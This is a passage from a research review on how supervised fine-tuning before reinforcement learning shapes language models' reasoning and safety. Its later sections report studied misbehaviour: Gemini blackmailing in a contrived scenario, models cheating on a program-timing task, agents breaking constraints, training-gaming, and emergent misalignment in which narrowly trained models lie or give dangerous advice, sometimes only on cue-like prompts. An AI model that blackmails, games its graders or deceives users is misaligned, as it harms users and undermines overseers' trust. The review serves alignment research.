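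The shortcuts began to spread only around training step 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps around training step 12,500. If training had stopped early, RL would have appeared only to strengthen the basic steps.

They also trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This worked faster at first but then levelled off, and the model made many more invalid contractions. The difference between the two methods is relevant to flawed demonstrations. Suppose *n* of the *G* attempts in a group succeed, and a certain feature appears in *k*<sup>+</sup> of the successes and *k*<sup>−</sup> of the failures. Adding up the GRPO scores of the attempts that contain it gives a total proportional to

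$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and three failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/4 − 3/4, or −0.5. GRPO therefore makes the step less likely. Imitation makes it more likely, because it copies everything in the one success that contains the step and ignores the failures. So RL can remove a flaw that SFT has taught if the flaw is more common in failed attempts. If the flaw is equally common in successes and failures, the difference is zero.

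The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before RL. Some of the new shortcuts worked on a pattern that training had never required.

RL can reach new answers even when it only strengthens steps the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 87% of the time. A pass@k test would count this as a new ability, although the model could already do each step half the time.

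### Learning to combine skills

Several other studies test whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has already learned separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models predict how functions transform a string of text, and concluded that models can acquire new skills during RL by combining old ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the arithmetic game Countdown. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and arrange their calculations in new ways, though some arrangements remained difficult.

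*OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer. RL often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed when a problem needed two of the skills together. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

The tasks a model practises during RL could explain much of this difference. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% after RL on the pairs, compared with 46.4% after RL on the original problems. Models with 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters also improved. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that practising skills separately may not be enough to learn to combine them, while practising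 combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

But combined practice sometimes fails if the starting policy wasn't trained on any combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) ran RL on chains of three to five algebra problems. When the SFT data included some two-part chains, RL substantially improved performance on the longer ones. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. The safer choice for a developer is to include a few demonstrations of each kind of combination the model will need.

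### Why the answers differ

Whether RL seems to have taught a model something new depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. On the graph-colouring task, RL seems to have taught it a great deal when we count one attempt, but nothing when we count 2,048. Both descriptions are valid. GRPO usually samples only about eight attempts per prompt, so a solution that appears once in 2,000 attempts is almost as useless to it as one that never appears.

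How much RL can gain also depends on the difficulty of the test. Given 256 attempts at each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 96.4% of MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, so few problems were left for RL to learn to solve. Researchers have found new abilities more easily on artificial tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, where the starting model almost always fails.

Longer RL gives new strategies more time to develop, as with the shortcuts in the artificial language, but it can also cause more losses. The outcome therefore depends on how the developer runs RL as well as how long it lasts. Wu and colleagues followed a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters through 300 steps of DAPO. On one set of olympiad problems, gains fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61.

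Lucky guesses are a concern when *k* is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Guessing could also favour the starting model, because RL concentrates a model's final answers. A trained model that is wrong tends to repeat the same wrong answer, while a starting model gives more varied answers and is sometimes right by chance.

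Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to problems that a model rarely got right. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the starting model had one for five of six problems, and the RL model for four of six. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole crossover, though it may inflate some scores at thousands of attempts.

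Nearly all of these models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many had fairly short RL runs on mathematics or code. The results describe particular training recipes from 2025 and 2026. They don't set a limit on how far RL can move current frontier systems, which developers train with far more compute and on a much wider range of tasks.

### How RL uses up entropy

RL can stop finding new solutions partly because it lowers the policy's entropy, even when that entropy starts high. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this drop in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance happened in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

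When they did nothing to preserve entropy, a simple formula fitted the relation between entropy *H* and performance *R*:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.6, accuracy is about 33% when entropy is 1 nat, 44% at 0.5 nats and 50% at zero. Performance stops at *b* − *a* because the model has no entropy left to trade for accuracy. For Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted the final scores 200 steps later to within about 0.5 points on mathematics and 1.9 on code.

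Under this formula, the final score, *b* − *a*, doesn't depend on the starting entropy, so a policy that starts with more entropy doesn't necessarily finish higher. If two policies share the same curve, the one with more entropy starts lower and ends with the same score. A gentler SFT stage would help only if it changed *a* or *b*, and the main experiments don't test whether it does because they started from base models. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relation may not be universal, since other researchers found different patterns.

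Entropy falls during RL because most of the rewards go to tokens that are already likely. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that slightly raising one token's score lowers entropy if the token's probability is above *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the current entropy, and raises entropy if it is below. Suppose the options in an algebra problem have probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. The entropy is 0.64 nats, so the threshold is about 53%. Rewarding the 80% option lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the others raises it. A full GRPO step has a slightly different threshold, but the pattern is similar. Likely tokens get most of the rewards because the model samples them most often and they are often right.

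To separate the effects of success and failure, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens from attempts that scored at or above their group's average, and another only on tokens from attempts at or below it. The first ended with an entropy of 0.015 nats and the second with 0.88 nats. Raising the probability of tokens from successful attempts was therefore the main cause of the collapse in entropy.

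Training on successes alone is close to SFT on the model's own correct answers. It raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 20.4% to 42.3%, but left pass@64 slightly below the starting model's. Training on failures alone, which leaves more alternatives open, raised accuracy to about the same level, 42.7%, and raised pass@64 by about five points.

### Clipping and entropy control

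GRPO limits how far one batch of attempts can change the policy by clipping the ratio between each token's new probability and its probability when the model sampled it. Once the ratio exceeds a limit, usually 1.2, GRPO stops rewarding further increases. A token at 80% can therefore rise to 96%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit, typically to about 1.28, so that rare but successful choices can gain probability faster.

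Another approach limits only the updates that reduce entropy most. Cui and colleagues look for tokens that combine high probability with an unusually good result. Their Clip-Cov method ignores a few of these tokens during training, while KL-Cov penalises changes to them. In verl's *Recipe*, documentation for an open-source RL library, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with a higher clipping limit and 52.2% with KL-Cov. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the two new methods gained only about two points on average.

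Jin, Gao and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One adds a reward for entropy whenever it falls below its level before training.

| Method | Entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward for entropy below its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

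Preserving entropy hardly changed accuracy on a single attempt, but it raised pass@64 by two to five points. A model can therefore improve without using up its entropy, contrary to what the fitted formula might suggest. But the benefit didn't extend far beyond mathematics. On programming and instruction-following tests, every method tried left average pass@64 below the starting model's 55.3%.

*SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) holds entropy near a chosen target to find out how much entropy is best. It adds extra attempts, under 2% of the total, to ordinary GRPO, and the model learns only from the extra attempts that succeed. The model samples them at a higher temperature when entropy is below the target, which brings in more unusual solutions, and at a lower temperature when entropy is above it.

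With an entropy target of 0.5 nats, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 54.8% on seven mathematics tests. Targets of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0 gave between 53.0% and 53.5%, and plain GRPO gave 51.6%. Performance peaked at an intermediate entropy, but only by a small margin, and more than half of the lead over the 0.25 target came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Since all four targets beat GRPO, avoiding entropy collapse seems to matter more than finding the exact level.

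Simpler remedies can lower performance when they are too strong. In the same experiments, a small reward for entropy gave 51.7%, about the same as GRPO, but a reward five times larger gave 47.2%. Raising the upper clipping limit to 1.5 lowered the average to 46.7%. Verma reports similar experience in practice, where Clip-Cov slowed some collapses without preventing them, while a run without it kept its entropy but progressed erratically. In other runs Verma describes, low entropy was a healthy sign that the model had settled on methods that worked.

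Wu and colleagues found that ProRL made the model's wording less predictable, raising average entropy per token from 0.44 to 0.52 nats. But the model's final answers became more alike, with their entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66.

### Can entropy control replace a careful start?

Entropy control weakens one argument for light SFT, because a developer who can hold entropy at a chosen level during RL has less reason to worry about a modest loss of variety beforehand. There is also weak evidence that SCOPE-RL increased the number of problems Qwen2.5-7B could solve. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model solved 86.7% of AIME 2024 after SCOPE-RL, compared with 80.0% for the starting model and 73.3% after plain GRPO. The gain over the starting model is only two problems, and with 512 attempts the starting model was slightly ahead.

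Restoring a model's entropy does not necessarily restore a particular skill. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL model until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so low entropy explained only part of the gap.

Raising the temperature does little to help RL sample choices that have become extremely rare. At a temperature of 1.2, the highest that SCOPE-RL uses, a token with a probability of one in a thousand becomes about three times as likely. A token with a probability of one in a million becomes about ten times as likely, but still only one in 100,000. If SFT has suppressed a method that far, or if the model never learned it, RL will rarely sample it at any entropy a developer would want. Including the method in the demonstrations is a much more direct solution.

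Entropy control may therefore make the amount of SFT less important, but not its content. None of these studies tested this by running RL with and without entropy control from both lightly and heavily fine-tuned copies of the same model. If the heavily fine-tuned copy caught up only when entropy was controlled, a developer could do more SFT and rely on entropy control during RL to keep the policy varied.

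## What developers report from their own training

Most of the experiments so far used small models, while developers' own reports describe what they did at full scale, and sometimes why. Several developers kept the first SFT stage small, but they usually filtered and polished the demonstrations in it. Their practice therefore supports light SFT much more than it supports flawed demonstrations.

### DeepSeek with and without a first SFT stage

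*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built from DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek's researchers trained the first, R1-Zero, by going straight to RL because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit its exploration, and they argued that answers written by people often leave out reflection and verification. The second reason is an objection to overly polished demonstrations. It doesn't support including mistakes, because correct demonstrations that show the checking would solve the problem.

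R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps of GRPO. But R1-Zero had already imitated solutions during pretraining. The base model's data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include these pages deliberately. The researchers say this data gave the model plausible solutions for RL to select from. A base model without it might not learn nearly as well from RL alone.

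R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added a first SFT stage with thousands of demonstrations, made in four steps:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each prompt, at a temperature of 1.
2. Programs kept the solutions with correct final answers and a readable format, and removed those with repetition or mixed languages.
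3. Another DeepSeek model rewrote the reasoning in a more natural style, following examples that people had edited.
4. People checked the results.

DeepSeek calls its motivation for polishing R1-Zero's raw reasoning "primarily product-driven", because users found first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. Although the researchers acknowledge that the raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people would think to write, they chose to polish it based on what they wanted users to see, and not necessarily on which demonstrations best prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

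The stage used little data, but the model may still have been trained hard to imitate each example. It ran for two to three epochs, with a learning rate that fell from 0.00005 to 0.000005. The starting rate was five times OLMo 2's peak and higher than the standard rate in the TARS safety study, although rates are hard to compare across projects. The amount of data is also uncertain. Lambert puts it at over 100,000 examples, while DeepSeek reports "thousands", and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the exact composition remains unknown.

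DeepSeek tested R1 after each of its four stages. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | R1 after first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | After final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
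| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

After its first RL stage, R1 trailed R1-Zero on both mathematics tests and on science, and it never caught up on CNMO or GPQA. R1 was well ahead on programming and instruction-following. R1's small SFT stage may have limited its later RL, but the two RL runs also differed in ways that could have contributed to the gap. R1's reward favoured reasoning in a single language, which DeepSeek found slightly lowered performance. R1's first RL stage limited answers to 32,768 tokens, while R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 from step 8,200 onwards, when its performance jumped. R1-Zero also wrote the solutions behind R1's first demonstrations, so R1 isn't an independent alternative to training without SFT.

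The second SFT stage was much larger, with about 800,000 demonstrations averaging more than 5,000 tokens each. About 600,000 were reasoning traces, and DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers. The final RL stage raised AIME accuracy by just 1.7 points, and most of its gains were in following instructions and matching user preferences. DeepSeek had already done a lot of RL on mathematics by then, so the small AIME gain doesn't show that the larger SFT stage left less room for improvement.

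### Small first stages with filtered data

Zhang and colleagues list DeepSeek, GLM-4.5, Kimi, Meta and Qwen among the developers that use only light SFT before RL. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it warned that SFT can over-constrain a model and restrict its exploration during RL. Qwen's developers recommended using few demonstrations and few training steps in the first stage of Qwen3. Controlled experiments by Kang and colleagues give these warnings some support. In some cases, RL worked much better on the base model than on a model that SFT had improved.

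Huawei used a larger first stage, with tens of thousands of long reasoning traces, according to *Pangu Embedded* (2025). Several models worked together to write the traces in deliberately varied reasoning patterns and styles. Huawei checked the quality of every trace, and people corrected some of them. Its stated aims were to make RL more stable and faster, and to use the traces to teach the model to detect its errors, reflect and correct itself.

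Mistral trained one reasoning model, Magistral Medium, with RL alone. *Magistral* (2025) says this was partly to explore how far pure RL could go and partly to rely only on Mistral's own models. Magistral Medium reached 90% on AIME 2024 by majority vote over repeated attempts. The smaller Magistral Small started with supervised fine-tuning on data from Magistral Medium. The paper also says that imitating another model's reasoning and then running RL can match DeepSeek-R1, so it doesn't present RL alone as the only good route.

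Mistral filtered its RL problems rather than its demonstrations. An older model attempted each mathematics problem 16 times, and the researchers removed the problems it never solved or nearly always solved. They trained a stronger model on the rest and used it to reassess the whole original collection, because the first model would have rejected many problems that were hard but solvable. The filtering reduced the collection from 699,000 problems to 38,000. It also made each group of attempts at a problem more likely to include both successes and failures, which is a proposed benefit of a more varied starting policy as well.

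Mistral also trained only on mixed groups, raised the upper clipping limit, and removed the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, all to keep the policy varied during RL. It found that telling the model to "Be as casual and as long as you want" increased entropy and improved exploration. A developer can therefore get some of the variety that RL needs from the choice of problems, the prompt and the RL settings.

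Developers commonly filter demonstrations for correctness. Zhang and colleagues describe pipelines at DeepSeek, ByteDance, Qwen and elsewhere that generate many solutions and keep the ones that pass a check. Lambert writes that many models start from heavily filtered and polished reasoning traces. Neither account describes a developer deliberately adding wrong or unsafe demonstrations to improve RL.

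Developers' use of filtered demonstrations is weak evidence against the claim that flawed ones can make better starting points. When a program can check answers, filtering takes little work, and a developer has little reason to pay for a second full-scale run on unfiltered data. The filters also tend to check only final answers, so they keep demonstrations that reach the right answer through the kind of detours that helped in the puzzle experiments.

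### Newer recipes with several specialist models

By 2026, many developers had moved away from training a single model with one SFT stage and then RL. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a pattern in which the developer trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or programming, usually with SFT and then RL. A general model then learns from all the specialists. Xiaomi introduced this pattern with MiMo Flash v2 in January, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra later used it with ten or more specialists. One motive is that RL on many kinds of task at once can improve some abilities while weakening others.

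The general model writes its own attempts instead of copying finished answers from the specialists. At each token, training reduces the KL divergence between its probabilities and those of the relevant specialist. Suppose the general model and the specialist both give "factor" and "expand" a probability of 50% in the earlier algebra problem. SFT on one demonstration that uses "factor" would lower the probability of "expand". This kind of training would leave both probabilities unchanged, because the divergence is already zero. It can therefore imitate a specialist closely without narrowing the policy to one sampled answer. Coverage still matters, though, because the specialist can only correct what the general model does in situations it reaches.

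Other developers kept closer to the older order. GLM-5 went through SFT and then separate RL stages for reasoning, agentic tasks, and general use. Kimi K2.5 had SFT on text only, followed by RL on text and images together. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 began with three specialist RL runs from a base model, combined their traces through SFT, and finished with more RL. We can't tell from the order of the stages how many demonstrations each developer used or how strongly it trained the model to imitate them, so we can't use these recipes to determine how light the SFT should be. They do show that developers increasingly use SFT to pass on what a model learned in an earlier RL run, which makes heavily polished, model-written demonstrations the natural choice.

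### How much of Gemini's safety behaviour comes from SFT

These reports are mostly about reasoning and general ability. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal post from June 2026, looks at safety. The company's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had finished only pretraining, and gave them SFT on Gemini's own mixture of data. They then compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through the rest of training, including RL. The tests measured:

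- how often a model acting as an agent breaks constraints to reach a goal
- how often it makes the wrong decision in a short alignment dilemma, and how often it notices that it is in a test
- how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it answers harmful ones unsafely
- how often it cheats when asked to speed up a program that a script it can't edit will time
- how often various unwanted behaviours appear in responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

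The SFT-only and released models scored about the same on all the evaluations. The team had expected otherwise, and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT combined. The result on cheating is especially surprising, because people often blame RL for cheating. The SFT-only model cheated about as often as the released one, so the released model must have learned most of this behaviour before RL.

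If this is right, a bad habit that SFT teaches could easily outlast RL. The TARS recipe, by contrast, relies on RL to replace unsafe responses with safe ones. Both could be true if the result depends on what RL rewards. TARS scored safety directly, whereas RL that mostly rewards correct mathematics and working code may have little effect on how a model handles a dilemma.

The comparison has no results for the pretrained models alone, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. One reader of the post asked what the team counted as SFT, since the term could cover any training that imitates text, including text from another version of the same model. Another suggested that Google's safety RL might be weak. Readers also raised the concern that the alignment tests might miss the properties that RL changes. The team warns that the finding may not apply to other companies' models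 or to later versions of Gemini.

RL may also have shaped the SFT data. If an earlier Gemini model learned a behaviour through RL and then wrote demonstrations for the next one, the new model would show the behaviour straight after SFT. In the comparison, SFT would appear to be the source of the behaviour, although it first came from RL. DeepSeek's second SFT stage passed on the results of RL in this way.

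### Why removing bad examples may not be enough

If SFT sets much of a model's safety behaviour, the obvious remedy is to remove the demonstrations that show unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, by the same team, reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits of Gemini after SFT:

- Negative emotion. Told repeatedly that it is wrong, the model expresses distress.
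- Date confusion. Asked to summarise documents from 2026, the model doubts that the year is really 2026.
- Blackmail. In a highly contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity, the model blackmails someone.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, a model that doesn't show these traits in the same way. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, changing only which models had written the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not with Olmo's original answers, which other open models had written. Answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 had a similar effect to Olmo's. Date confusion and blackmail therefore came largely from the demonstrations. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts than on which model answered them.

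The next experiment compared replacing answers with removing them. The team selected the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date to test date confusion, and the 540 where an answer involved role-play to test blackmail. The same pattern held for both.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Does the model show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
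| Removed | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost as much as before |

So 5–7% of the data was enough to produce or prevent each trait, yet deleting the same data made almost no difference. The SFT formula suggests a reason. A replacement answer trains the model towards different behaviour on that kind of prompt. When the prompt is deleted instead, the model relies on what it learned from the other demonstrations, which still came from Gemini.

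The team isn't sure how the remaining answers pass on the trait. They may contain versions too mild for the filter to catch, or the model may infer from all the answers what sort of assistant would write them and then behave like that assistant in other ways. The results count against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from unrelated data written by a model that began with the same parameters. Here, the teacher and student began with different parameters. At least two of the traits, date confusion and blackmail, weren't fixed in pretraining, since different answers removed them.

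Blackmail spread particularly easily. It increased when the training data included Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where Gemini or Olmo had refused, although these answers were under 1% of the data and contained refusals. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that a model that learns to imitate the role-play also learns to blackmail. A filter that looked only for blackmail or harmful advice would miss both these answers and the role-play.

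These results are preliminary, and Olmo may avoid blackmail partly because it rarely detects the opportunity. The team also stopped after SFT in these experiments, so the claim that such traits would survive RL is based on the earlier comparison of Gemini models, which did not include these training runs.

A test of unsafe demonstrations in the TARS recipe may need an extra condition. Comparing unfiltered traces with a filtered set could show little difference even if the unsafe traces do harm, because the same teacher wrote the traces that remain after filtering. A third set should keep every prompt but replace the unsafe answers with safe ones, preferably from another model. The claim that flawed demonstrations make better starting points can hold for mathematics and fail for safety. An arithmetic error mostly affects arithmetic, where the reward penalizes it, but an unsafe answer can teach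 a habit that appears on prompts the reward never covers.

### Whether a good start lasts

In a July 2026 post, *Why study alignment interventions on pre-RL checkpoints?*, Geodesic argues for working on this stage of training, mainly because of the lock-in that its toy models illustrate (described in the section on theory). For example, a model could earn the same reward for completing a coding task whether it expressed contentment or distress, and RL could then amplify whichever tendency was more common at the start. Gemini's negative emotion might be such a trait, although the Gemini comparison found little change in either direction on the behaviours it measured.

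Geodesic Research says in announcing its research plans that long RL on practical tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment, because it can reward apparent success or unauthorised actions. The group wants to find training data that makes a model less likely to try such behaviour during RL, or to learn it when RL rewards it. Edward Young and others there are comparing ways to prevent an early form of training-gaming, which they predict RL will select for. Training-gaming means behaving well in training for the sake of the reward.

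OpenAI has evidence that RL can change this kind of behaviour substantially. In an experiment described on its alignment blog, it took copies of a model from different points in an RL run, before any safety training. It fine-tuned each copy so that the grader and another authority appeared to want different things, then measured whose preference the copy followed. Later copies favoured the grader more strongly, while differences in how much they favoured the other authorities stayed fairly small. OpenAI also reports that training a model to behave beneficially in one area improved its alignment in unrelated areas and made it harder to steer towards bad behaviour. RL can therefore make a model's dispositions better or worse, depending on what is rewarded. Google's finding that RL changed little may be specific to how it trained Gemini.

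Some evidence suggests that influences from before RL can last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining on text about AI behaviour had effects that weakened during later training but did not disappear. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that earlier studies had not checked whether such effects survive the reasoning training of frontier models. Geodesic is now running similar tests on Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter model, by preparing it in different ways and then training it with RL that resembles a developer's own.

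## Experiments on what imitating unsafe answers leaves behind

Rewarding correct sums will fix a model's wrong ones, but imitating unsafe answers may teach it something broader, such as that an assistant doesn't care what happens to the user. If RL then rewards safe answers, the model can earn the reward either by unlearning this broader lesson or by learning to behave well only on prompts that resemble the ones in training.

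### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have studied the effects of imitating unsafe answers mostly through emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers to one narrow kind of request makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting model also lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed extremist views, none of which appeared in the training data.

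*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two control experiments that helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore seemed to depend on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it, rather than on the flawed code alone.

Rates of misaligned answers depend heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% even after training on two sets of unusual preferences with no malicious content, one of them about aesthetics.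 A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence about unsafe demonstrations unless a model trained in the same way on harmless ones has a clearly lower rate.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect outside code too. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Training on any set of wrong answers led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

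The inclusion of mathematics suggests that the wrong solutions in earlier sections may be less harmless than they seemed, because those experiments measured accuracy and not how the model behaved on other subjects. But those solutions were mostly failed attempts to get the right answer, whereas OpenAI's researchers told GPT-4o to answer wrongly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data, lists four features of the data that drive it, including whether the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional rather than random. Honest mistakes are therefore probably less dangerous than deliberate ones, although a direct comparison on the same problems would be better evidence.

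### Why a narrow habit might spread

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The feature most closely tied to misalignment was also highly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

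They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening one feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well.

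A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model treats its next answer as coming from either a careful assistant or a malicious one, with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the careful one. If a piece of deliberately bad advice is nine times as likely to come from the malicious assistant, four independent examples multiply the malicious assistant's odds by 9<sup>4</sup>, or 6,561, making it the more likely source by more than six to one. A sincere but failed attempt at a hard problem is about equally likely to come from either assistant, so it would barely change the odds. Real training changes a model far more gradually, but the calculation helps to explain why two equally wrong answers could have very different effects.

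### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues tested how clean a dataset has to be by varying the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. With only 5% bad data, the models still scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature linked to questionable characters became noticeably more active.

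Dubiński and colleagues showed that such a score can miss misalignment. They mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful answers in the training data, then asked the model the usual test questions with and without an instruction to write its answer as a Python string. The instruction made the prompt look a little like the coding data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, code-like prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like prompt |
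|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model shows conditional misalignment when it misbehaves only if something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. Removing most of the insecure code from GPT-4o's training data barely reduced its misalignment on code-like prompts, and some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

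The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish was unsafe to eat and every other dish was normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers reworded three of those questions to mention fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, between 1.4% and 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

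Nobody knows how many of the reasoning traces in the TARS recipe were unsafe, but these results suggest that even a small share may not be safe. All the TARS demonstrations responded to openly harmful requests, so the natural test for conditional misalignment would use harmless prompts that resemble those requests.

### Light training limits the spread more than the habit

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the best evidence on how the amount of training on unsafe answers affects misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. The open models made one pass through 5,400 examples, with checkpoints saved along the way. To measure misalignment, the researchers had each model complete 240 neutral sentences and used another model to score the results from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if the copy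 trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code.

Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs, and three more in one of the two. The misalignment usually came late. DeepSeek-V3.1 still behaved normally after 8 of 40 training steps, or about 1,000 examples, and misbehaved only with further training. On GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default reduced the gap between the insecure and secure copies from 2.38 points to 0.56.

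Light SFT can stop a bad habit from spreading to other tasks while leaving the habit itself almost intact. The models in these experiments were trained to write insecure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they had learned an average of 93% of that habit by the last saved copy that still behaved normally on other tasks. GPT-4o kept 97.7% of it at the lower learning rate. A developer who relies on RL to remove the habit therefore still needs a reward that detects it.

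Stopping early also worked much less well when the bad answers more closely resembled answers to ordinary questions about harm. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average only 39% of the way through training. No stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that misalignment usually rose steadily as models fitted the training data better, for example in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice, and that changing the learning schedule made little difference. Unsafe answers to people's requests resemble bad medical or financial advice more than they resemble insecure code, so the safe amount of training on them is probably smaller.

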